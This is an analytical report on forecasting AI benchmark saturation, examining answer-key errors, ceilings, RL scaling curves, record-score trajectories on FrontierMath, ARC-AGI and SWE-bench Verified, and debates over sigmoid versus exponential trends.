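Correcting a benchmark also means that its old and new scores can't be compared directly. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board while rankings stayed broadly similar. Anyone who combines scores from the two versions will mistake part of that rise for progress.

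### Answers that the question doesn't determine

A question can limit scores even when its answer key contains no mistake, because the prompt may not contain enough information to identify the answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for this case:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone sees the prompt X, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. If the prompt removes all of it, R* is 1. If it removes less, a larger model or more training data cannot make up the difference, because processing the prompt cannot add information about the answer.

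Majumdar divides the shortfall into two parts. One comes from facts that the prompt omits but could include, such as the name of the function that a hidden test expects. The other comes from matters of taste, as in creative writing, where no further information would settle which answer is right. The first part may explain why GPT-5.2 could solve supposedly impossible software problems. The theory assumes that a model has only the prompt to work from, but a model that has memorized the original code already has the missing fact.

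R* is a share of information, so an R* of 0.8 doesn't mean that the highest possible score is 80%. Majumdar offers some evidence from real scores. Most of the writing benchmarks in the comparison had top scores that were close together and well below the maximum. Where top scores on mathematics benchmarks were equally close together, they were nearly perfect. The theory predicts this pattern, but it could also appear if current models share a weakness in writing that later models will overcome.

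### Where top scores bunch together

That comparison uses the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, which helps when nobody has audited a benchmark. The index is

S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the top scores, measured in standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as highly saturated when S is at least 0.7.

One study of 60 benchmarks looked for properties that distinguish the 29 highly saturated ones from the other 31. In a regression that included all the properties, age and the number of test questions had the most consistent associations with saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and those with more questions were less saturated. Neither keeping the test questions private nor requiring written answers instead of multiple choice made a reliable difference, though only four of the benchmarks kept their questions private.

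A benchmark's age alone is only weakly related to saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. If they are right, the last gains on a benchmark depend partly on years of exposure that came after the first gains.

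The effect of test size follows partly from the formula. More questions reduce the standard error, which increases R and lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. Top scores of 90% and 88% give an index of 0.98 on a test with 100 questions and 0.82 on one with 10,000. A larger test can separate closely matched models for longer, so the association is useful to anyone designing a benchmark, but it doesn't help a forecaster predict how high scores can go or how quickly they will get there.

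### Training methods that start slowly and end higher

Even on a test without faults, some ways of training a model lead to a lower final score than others. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, from October 2025, measures this for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Researchers at Meta and several universities spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), mostly on training a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. They tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted this curve to the pass rate:

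pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the level at which the curve flattens, and C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain is reached. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of compute, with slope B. This single slope still governs both ends of the curve, but the final level is a separate parameter.

The table shows the fitted values for four of the larger runs.

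| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer reasoning (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (2,048 attempts per update instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Longer reasoning and larger batches both slowed the start and raised the final level. By these figures, the standard run had made 79% of its total gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer reasoning had made only 18%. Someone comparing the two at that point would have preferred the standard run, which ended lower. The 0.035 difference in A is modest, but it exceeds the 0.02 margin that the researchers derived from three repeats of the standard run.

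In the first round of experiments, the researchers changed one part of a simple baseline at a time. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, and replacing the loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise) also raised it by a large margin. PipelineRL, a method that keeps the processors busier, mainly made training more efficient. The method of normalising rewards hardly mattered.

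The division between choices that raise the final level and choices that speed up the climb is not clear-cut. The researchers combined the best options into the standard recipe and then reversed them one at a time. In these runs, the final level (A) stayed within the margin of error, and most of the differences were in efficiency (B). Going back to the old loss function, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 and left A about the same. A choice that raises the final level in one recipe may affect only the speed in another, which makes it hard to predict how a new training method will change a benchmark's curve.

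When they fit the curve, the researchers leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which is about one pass through the training problems. The pass rate rises quickly and almost in a straight line during this period, and only later follows the S-curve. Less stable recipes can also stall or jump early on for reasons unrelated to where they end. For the stable recipes, leaving these points out made almost no difference. In the longest run, the estimate of A from the first 50,000 GPU-hours was 0.645 with or without them.

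That run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours and levelled off at about 0.65, so the forecast was accurate. A power law fitted to the same points, from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, predicted a final pass rate of 100%. This is good evidence for an S-curve with an adjustable ceiling. However, by the fitted values, the run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and the curve had clearly begun to flatten. The forecast covered the stretch from 93% to about 98% of the gain, so it doesn't show that anyone could have estimated the ceiling from the first gains.

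A benchmark's record scores come from many methods. If developers switch from a method that improves quickly at first to one that reaches a higher final score, later records follow the new method's curve, while the slope of the early scores describes a method they no longer use.

### Limits that hold still and limits that move

Zhang and colleagues tested how much such changes matter across thousands of publicly available models. Their 98th-percentile curves show a limit on the scores developers have achieved with a given amount of pre-training compute. This limit can be far below the benchmark's ceiling. At 10^24 FLOP, it is 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Lvl 5, a set of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark.

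One study divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, fitted an S-curve to each period, and compared it with the scores of models from the next. If the limit had not moved, about 98% of the newer models should have scored below the old curve. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the actual share was within two percentage points of 98%. More of the newer models than expected scored above the curve on MATH Lvl 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

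Zhang and colleagues evaluated another 2,400 models, some released as late as March 2026. The old limits mostly held except on MATH Lvl 5, where the limit rose mainly for models with a lot of pre-training compute.

The likely reason is that some benchmarks leave more room for improvement after pre-training. On MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, models with only pre-training already scored close to the limit. On MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval they scored far below it, so better post-training methods could raise scores more. A forecaster who treated the early limit on MATH Lvl 5 as fixed would have predicted too low a plateau.

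Even the stable limits hold only for a given amount of compute. In a separate analysis by model size, the attainable score on MMLU-Pro for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52% between the earliest and latest dates in the data. Developers now train models of that size on far more text, which uses more compute and probably explains part of the rise. On MATH Lvl 5, the attainable score for the same size rose from 3% to 94%.

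## Four benchmarks from first gains to saturation

If a benchmark follows a logistic curve and capability grows steadily, the logit of the record score should rise by the same amount every month. The table compares the monthly rise before and after a middle date on four difficult benchmarks, assuming a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. The rates were calculated for this report from reported scores.

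| Benchmark | First score | Middle score | Last score | Early rate | Late rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.25% (July 2025) | 48% (May 2026) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 95.8% (November 2026) | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 30.16% (July 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 13.4% (early 2025) | – | 61.4% (September 2026) | 0.12 | – |

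The rate of progress more than tripled on FrontierMath, fell to about a quarter of its early level on ARC-AGI-2 and barely changed on ARC-AGI-3. Some of these differences come from changes to the tests rather than from the models.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the research-level part of FrontierMath. On launch day, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score, 6.25%, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction-market question that opened that day. That score is three of the 48 private problems. GPT-5 Pro later solved six (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 19%. By May 2026 the best reported score was 48%, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site.

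These scores lie close to a logistic curve. The logit rose by about 0.29 a month up to November and by about 0.23 a month from November to May. Longer attempts may explain part of the early rise, because in November Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold. A line through the July and May scores would have predicted 97.6% about 14 months after May. GPT-6 Astra reached that score in four months, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

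Epoch AI corrected the test in between, and the new version has 43 problems in this tier, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. GPT-5.5, a model from April, scored about 75% on the new version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. If 48% was the record on the old problems in May, much of the apparent leap came from correcting the test.

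A lower ceiling for the old version explains this well. If models could earn no points on the 19 faulty problems out of 50, the ceiling was 62%, and a score of 48% was 77% of that maximum. That is very close to GPT-5.5's score on the corrected problems. The true ceiling was probably a little higher, but models did lose points they deserved. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had rejected correct answers that GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had given to one problem.

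With a ceiling of 62% for the old scores, the early rate becomes 0.34 a month, and the forecast for reaching 97.6% moves from 14 months after May to about seven months after. Progress still sped up, to 0.61 a month, but that is 1.8 times the early rate instead of 3.6 times. On the corrected version alone, the pace was steady at about 0.6 a month, both from GPT-5.5 in April to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June (87.8%) and from Fable 5 to Astra.

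Even the remaining speed-up depends on very few questions. Two of the 43 problems are public, and Astra's 97.6% matches 40 correct answers on the other 41. With 39 correct, it would have scored 95.1%, a level the adjusted forecast reaches five months after May. The adjusted history is therefore fairly close to a single slope, but this became clear only through an audit that came after most of the gains.

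OpenAI's access to the problems may also have distorted the results. The company funded FrontierMath and has seen 28 of the original 48 private problems with their solutions. But five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were among the 20 that Epoch AI had held back, and Fable 5 reached 87.8% although Anthropic had no such access.

### ARC-AGI-2

In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, a system must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. No system scored above 5% in early 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *GPT-5.2 · ARC-AGI-2*. The top score then rose quickly until February 2026. The later top scores come from *Results*, a table kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

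| Date | Record score | Logit | Monthly rise since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | −3.5 | – |
| 5 December 2025 | 54% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 9 July 2026 | 92.5% | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 September 2026 | 95.0% | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| 17 November 2026 | 95.8% | 3.1 | 0.1 |

The logit of the score rose by 5.2 in the nine months up to February and by only 1.4 in the nine months after. GPT-5.5 was still at 85.0% in late April, according to There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2*. A logistic curve through the May and February scores would have predicted a score of 95.8% two and a half months after February, and a Gompertz curve would have predicted it four months after February, both much too early.

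Faulty tasks are an unlikely cause of the slowdown. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public attempted each task and at least two solved it. Even if faulty tasks capped scores at 95.8%, the lowest cap consistent with the November score, progress from February to July would still have been less than half as fast as before.

A small group of much harder tasks fits the record better. ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark's predecessor, shows a similar pattern. Fable 5 scored 98.5% on it in June 2026, and nine later models in ARC Prize's table have matched that score exactly, but none of them has beaten it. Near the top, each gain also depends on very few tasks. On a set of 120 tasks, the size of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set, the rise from 95.0% to 95.8% is one more task solved.

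The record depends on which systems count. In early December 2025, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, according to Longterm Wiki, which reproduces ARC Prize's announcement. The 54% in the table belongs to Poetiq, a company whose system used Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers repeatedly, at $30 per task. The winner of that year's ARC Prize contest scored 24.03% on a separate private set, according to ARC Prize (2025). In logits, the gap between the lowest and highest of these scores equals more than two months of progress at the early rate. This makes the rates on either side of December uncertain, but the contrast between the two nine-month periods doesn't depend on the December score.

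### ARC-AGI-3

The next version replaced the puzzles with unfamiliar turn-based games. A system gets no instructions, so it must explore each game to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with human players. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every frontier system scored below 1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

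A logistic curve through that score and Claude Opus 5's 30.16% on 24 July predicts 66% for 3 September, close to the 62.7% Astra scored that day. The match is much weaker evidence that one slope governs the whole curve when the scores between those two points are considered. Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5% around 1 June, and GPT-5.6 raised it to 7.78% on 9 July. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted for September on each date, using only the launch score and the latest record.

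| Date of forecast | Record on that date | Forecast for 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 1.5% | 7% |
| 9 July | 7.78% | 27% |
| 24 July | 30.16% | 66% |

The forecast became accurate only after the record had reached 30%. The logit rose by about 0.5 a month until June, by 1.4 a month from then until 9 July, and at a rate of 3.3 a month over the next two weeks. After GPT-5.6's result, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* extrapolated the trend to saturation by the end of the year. That was reasonable given the scores at that point, but it underestimated how much they would rise within two weeks.

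Scores this close to zero were also a poor measure of which models were better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 only 0.18%, although both were newer than Opus 4.6. In logits, the gap between 0.18% and 0.50% is about as large as Astra's lead over Opus 5 would be if Astra, which replaced Opus 5 at the top of the table, had scored 55%.

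Several things besides general ability may have made progress uneven. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explains that in June it changed its default prompt to invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next, and that it didn't retest the six earlier models because of the cost. Part of the rise to 1.5% may come from that change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Opus 5 may have benefited from being developed after the test format became public, since it gained less on a private puzzle benchmark. ARC Prize attributes the gain to stronger logical reasoning.

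The scoring may also contribute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a frontier model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays it about as efficiently as people do. Its score on that game then jumps from very low to nearly full marks. If models start to understand many games at about the same time, the average score also rises abruptly.

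The harness, the software that connects a model to the games, matters even more. Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. Using that figure for September would give a late rate of 5.7 a month, five times the early one, and would make the early gains look badly misleading. ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the fair comparison between companies.

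No fixed correction can convert scores from one harness to the other. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that retaining reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, a logit gain of 1.4. For Astra at its highest reasoning effort, changing the harness raised the logit by 3.7. ARC Prize's table also lists 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon in October and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. The table doesn't label the harness, but it gives Astra 99.95%, so these are probably Provider Adapter scores. They show the benchmark is saturated under those conditions, but they can't extend the Standard series beyond 62.7%.

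Reasoning effort differs within the Standard series too. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says that the model was run only at High effort because the testing window was short, whereas Astra's 62.7% is at Max. Astra scored 54.8% at High, and using that score would lower the late rate from 1.0 to about 0.8 a month. The two companies' effort settings may not be equivalent, so neither rate is clearly right.

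### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has not saturated, so it has no late rate to compare. Its text-only record rose from 13.4% to 61.4% in about a year and a half, an average of 0.12 logits a month and by far the slowest rate of the four benchmarks. The pace may have changed during that time, as it did on ARC-AGI-2, but two scores are too few to tell.

Scores with tools such as web search form a separate series. OpenAI lists 63.8% for Fable 5 and 65.0% for Fable 5.1, released nearly three months later, but 57.2% for Astra. A forecaster who added these scores to the text-only record would mistake the benefit of tools for progress in the models. As this ranking suggests, the model with the most recent record on one benchmark may trail on another.

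### Whether the general pace explains the differences

The general pace of AI progress probably explains little of why record scores on these benchmarks sped up or slowed down, because Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose by about 14 to 16 points a year throughout this period. A change in the general pace would also have to affect benchmarks in the same direction, but in 2026 progress sped up on FrontierMath and slowed down on ARC-AGI-2. A faster general pace would explain some of the speedup on FrontierMath, but it would make the slowdown on ARC-AGI-2 harder to explain.

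A comparison of two OpenAI models removes most of the differences in dates and developers. GPT-6 Astra came out eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (Standard harness) | 7.78% | 62.7% | 3.0 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (corrected) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 2.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 0.4 |

If each benchmark has one slope, gains can differ between benchmarks, but the benchmark with the steeper slope should gain more in every period. In the earlier period, the logit rose faster on ARC-AGI-2 than on FrontierMath (0.58 a month against 0.34, after adjusting for the faulty problems), yet Astra gained five times as much on FrontierMath as on ARC-AGI-2.

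One more mistake on FrontierMath would cut Astra's gain there from 2.1 to 1.4, so sampling error could explain part of that gap, but it would probably not reverse the order. A more plausible explanation is that OpenAI may have improved Astra's mathematics more than its handling of visual puzzles, in which case the two gains reflect different increases in capability.

Three benchmarks are too few to estimate how closely early and late rates of improvement correlate, and these three are not a random sample. They are well known partly because their scores rose from almost nothing to very high in little more than a year. Benchmarks on which models made early gains and then stalled would attract less attention, so comparing famous benchmarks probably overstates how often fast early progress continues until saturation.

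## Forecasting saturation dates under each view

Forecasters who think early gains help predict later ones fit a curve to every available score. Those who doubt it discard most of the early scores and wait for later ones. If the best score on a new benchmark has risen from 10% to 30% in six months, and random guessing would score zero, only the first group can already forecast a date for reaching 90%.

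### Fitting one curve to all the scores

If the two ends of the curve are linked, the forecaster plots the logits of all the scores against release date, fits a straight line and extends it to the target. Scores near chance should count for less because their logits are noisier. On a test the size of GPQA Diamond, a normalised score of 5% should get about a twentieth of the weight of a score of 50%.

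In the example, the logit rises from −2.20 to −0.85 in six months, or 0.225 a month. At that rate, it reaches 2.20, the logit of a 90% score, 13.5 months later. Other S-curves are extrapolated the same way, each with its own transformation. The table gives months after the 30% score, assuming a ceiling of 100% and steady growth in capability.

| Curve | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 3.3 | 9.2 | 12.6 |
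| Logistic | 3.8 | 13.5 | 24.2 |
| Gompertz | 5.1 | 22.5 | 44.3 |

The forecasts for 50% differ by less than two months, so the curve's shape matters little for predicting when models will pass the midpoint. But the forecasts for 99% differ by more than two and a half years. Measurement error matters less than the curve's shape here. Correcting the first score from 10% to 12% would delay the logistic forecast for 90% by only about two and a half months.

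### Fitting only the last straight stretch

If the ends follow separate laws, the forecaster can plot the remaining error on logarithmic axes and extend the last straight stretch, as Finnveden described in his reply to Caballero. When only release dates are available and compute grows at a steady rate, a power law means the remaining error shrinks by the same percentage every month.

This method gives a poor forecast when applied to the first two scores in the example. The remaining error fell from 90% to 70%, or about 4% a month, and at that rate the score would take another 46 months to reach 90%. That is twice as long as even the Gompertz curve predicts, because the final power law has probably not begun. For noisy data, Finnveden suggests fitting only scores above about 50%. This avoids the mistake, but it means waiting for such scores.

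Suppose the record reaches 50% four months later, and consider two possible scores four months after that.

| Score four months after 50% | Further months to 90% | Further months to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 14 | 40 |
| 75% | 5 | 19 |

These forecasts don't use the original rise from 10% to 30%. They rely on only two scores, so in practice the forecaster would wait for several more.

If the curve really is logistic, discarding the early scores makes the forecast too late. The score would be 71% four months after the midpoint and would take another 5.8 months to reach 90%. A power law through the 50% and 71% scores predicts 7.8 months, and for 99% it predicts 25 months when the true answer is 16. This happens because, at these scores on a logistic curve, the remaining error is still shrinking by a larger fraction each month.

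A wrong ceiling also distorts the line. If the score has risen from 50% to 75% and the ceiling is 92%, the remaining error has fallen from 42 points to 17 and must fall to 2 for the score to reach 90%. That last drop takes 9.5 months, compared with 5.3 months if the ceiling is 100%.

### Averaging over shapes and ceilings

A forecaster who doesn't know which curve or ceiling is right can calculate the date for several combinations. This table gives the number of months for the raw score to rise from 30% to 90%.

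| Curve | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 92% | Ceiling 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 9 | 11 | never |
| Logistic | 14 | 20 | never |
| Gompertz | 23 | 35 | never |

Under all nine combinations, the score reaches 50% in three to six months. Three of them never reach 90%, so the forecaster can't calculate an average date for 90% but can average the probabilities of reaching it by a given date. If all nine are equally likely, the chance of reaching 90% is 22% within one year, 56% within two years and 67% within three.

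Equal weights are a starting point. A forecaster should shift weight towards the higher ceilings if an audit finds few faulty questions, and towards the Gompertz curve if there is evidence of a long tail of hard questions. When only two early scores are available, the choice of weights has a large effect on the forecast.

### Backtests against compute and capability

In a backtest, a forecaster fits a curve to the scores of weaker models and checks its predictions against the withheld scores of stronger ones. David Owen did this in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), using models of 36 sizes whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. He fitted sigmoids to average scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench. When he extrapolated by up to one order of magnitude of compute, the average error was 6 percentage points,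 and it grew with longer extrapolations.

The method needed models that had already made some progress. When scores rose steeply, it could not forecast far ahead from weak models' results. Individual tasks were also harder to predict than averages. More than half had errors below 10%, but a few, particularly multiple-choice tasks, had much larger errors.

Owen also forecast that models would reach 80% on BIG-Bench, his figure for human-level performance, at around 6×10^25 FLOP, with about a 90% chance of reaching it by 5×10^26 FLOP. No model had reached 80% yet, so the backtest can provide little evidence about how BIG-Bench scores approach the ceiling.

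The forecast is hard to check because it is in units of compute, adjusted to what an ideally trained model would need. Developers no longer publish training compute for most frontier models, so *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used release dates instead.

Compute has another weakness as a horizontal axis, since some developers get more capability than others from the same amount. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) replaces compute with a measure of capability built from other benchmarks. The paper reduces the scores of 77 models on eight standard tests to three numbers per model, which capture about 97% of the variation. It then fits a sigmoid that predicts a new task's score from a weighted sum of these numbers.

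They tried this on four BIG-Bench tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent", meaning that scores stay near chance and then rise suddenly. They fitted the curves to weaker models' scores and used them to predict the scores of stronger models. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Task | Forecast from training compute | Forecast from capability |
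|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Ruan and colleagues report that scores from models only slightly better than chance were often enough to predict where the steep rise would occur. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them against 20 models collected by September, with similar success. This is good evidence that a sigmoid fitted to weak models can predict a steep rise when its horizontal axis measures capability well.

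The method doesn't give a saturation date by itself. Ruan and colleagues placed stronger models on the horizontal axis using those models' own scores on the standard tests. Someone forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet must first forecast those scores, and any errors in them carry over to the benchmark forecast.

A developer who controls the training can avoid some of these problems. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 small models to predict the accuracy of two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, trained on the same data mix. They first predicted each larger model's loss on the correct answers, then used a sigmoid to convert that loss to accuracy. The 13-billion-parameter model used about 200 times as much compute as the largest small model.

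The forecasts were within about 2 points of the true scores on four of the eight tasks, including MMLU, and were off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. The highest score in the test was the 13-billion-parameter model's 87.2% on ARC-Easy, and the forecast for it was 10 points too low.

Bhagia and colleagues also added an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, because the fit sometimes failed on tasks where the small models performed poorly. This makes the fit more stable, but an assumption then determines where the curve levels off.

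### Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts that can now be compared with what happened. They extended a straight line through the best models' ratings over time on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then used a sigmoid to convert the predicted rating into a benchmark score. When they tested this method on older benchmarks, the typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a sigmoid fitted directly to release dates. Some of these tests involved predicting scores only two months ahead.

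For SWE-bench Verified, they made one forecast for models running in a simple agent program and another for the best publicly reported systems, which often used elaborate software built for the benchmark. At the time, the best public system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2%, while the same model scored about 33% in their simple program.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, January 2026 | 54% | 77.8% (February 2026) |
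| Best system, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Best system reaches 90% | March 2026 | by April 2026 |
| Simple agent reaches 90% | January 2028 | by September 2026 |

The forecast for the best systems in January was 6 points too high. Claude Opus 4.5 had set the record of 80.9% in November and still led in late December, according to *Claude 4.5 Benchmarks on Hugging Face and Industry Coding Standards* (2025). There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists no higher score until Claude Opus 4.7's 87.6% on 16 April. An April leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), lists Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made generally available, at 93.9%. That model still led in late May, according to Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

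The record therefore passed 90% within about a month of the predicted date, although progress was uneven. The match may be partly luck. Pimpale and colleagues fixed the ceiling at 100%, but OpenAI's audit later found faulty problems and signs that models had memorized some solutions. Memorization would have brought the 90% score forward, which may have offset the delay from a ceiling lowered by faulty problems.

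This forecast is also weak evidence about early gains, because the best public systems had already passed 60% when Pimpale and colleagues made it. Their forecast for simple agents is a better test because it started at about 33%, and it was much too low. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a similarly simple program, according to Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*. The logit rose by about 2.0 from its value at 33%, compared with a forecast rise of 0.9. By 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% with the same program, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That was 16 months before Pimpale and colleagues expected simple agents to reach 90%.

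The most likely cause is faster progress in the models rather than an unexpected change in the curve's shape. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts could be too low because most of their data predated reasoning models, which spend more computation on each problem. The gap between simple and elaborate agents also shrank from 29 points to about 3, perhaps because reasoning models can do much of what the elaborate software used to do.

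For the best systems, they gave a 95% interval for reaching 90% that ran from October 2025 to September 2027. They obtained it by refitting a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% to 10,000 random resamples of their data, so it left out uncertainty about the curve's shape and ceiling. Including that uncertainty would have widened the interval.

### When there is no known ceiling

Forecasting a plateau is harder for measures that have no maximum. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR found that horizons had been growing exponentially since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the data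 supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth.

They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. A sigmoid is at half its final height there, so this curve levels off at twice its June 2025 value. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of about 3.6 hours, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), so the plateau should have been no higher than roughly 7 hours. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

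The failed sigmoid had fitted past data well, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they chose their sigmoid to minimise this error, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons.

Even a fair comparison might not have helped. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* compares the standard logistic curve with the exponential 0.51e^(0.69x). Their respective values are 0.27 and 0.26 one unit before the logistic curve's midpoint, 0.50 and 0.51 at the midpoint, and 0.73 and 1.02 one unit after it. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, but a time horizon can keep growing, so early data give little warning of a plateau in a time horizon.

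Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which the time horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for the boost from reasoning. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May, too early to test this prediction. Ge and colleagues say they did not intend a rigorous forecast and that the outcome depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives.

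Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, uses their paper as his main example of a common mistake. He accepts that every exponential trend eventually flattens, but argues that we can't infer from this when it will happen. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and solar power forecasters that growth was about to slow, but both trends continued for years. The airspeed record did eventually flatten, but only after several generations of engines had succeeded one another.

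Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. When we don't understand that, he recommends Lindy's law, under which a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted t years has a t/(t + s) probability of lasting at least s more. If AI progress has followed its current trend for seven years, the chance that it stops within the next two is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

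Lindy's law doesn't apply directly to a benchmark score, which has to stop rising at its ceiling, but it can apply to the pace of progress. In the six-month example, the logistic forecast for reaching 90% requires the logit to keep rising at the same rate for another 13.5 months. Lindy's law gives this a probability of 6/19.5, or 31%. The other 69% includes cases where the pace speeds up as well as cases where it slows down, so it is not the probability that the forecast is too early.

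The best reply to Alexander is that a continuing exponential also needs a justification. Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, objects that METR's trend comes with no advance statement of which observations would show that growth isn't exponential, rather than just that the estimated rate is wrong. Runchey points to a model from the study of financial bubbles that predicts a range of dates for an abrupt change and fails if the range passes without one. METR has too few data points to fit the model's seven parameters reliably, so Runchey offers it as an example of a forecast that could fail and doesn't claim that it describes AI.

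Benchmark forecasters can meet Runchey's demand more easily because the ceiling limits the possible outcomes. In the six-month example with a ceiling of 100%, the Gompertz curve predicts a score of 72% a year after the 30% result, the logistic predicts 86% and the complementary log-log predicts 98%. A forecaster who chooses the logistic curve could say in advance that a score below 75% would count as a failed forecast.
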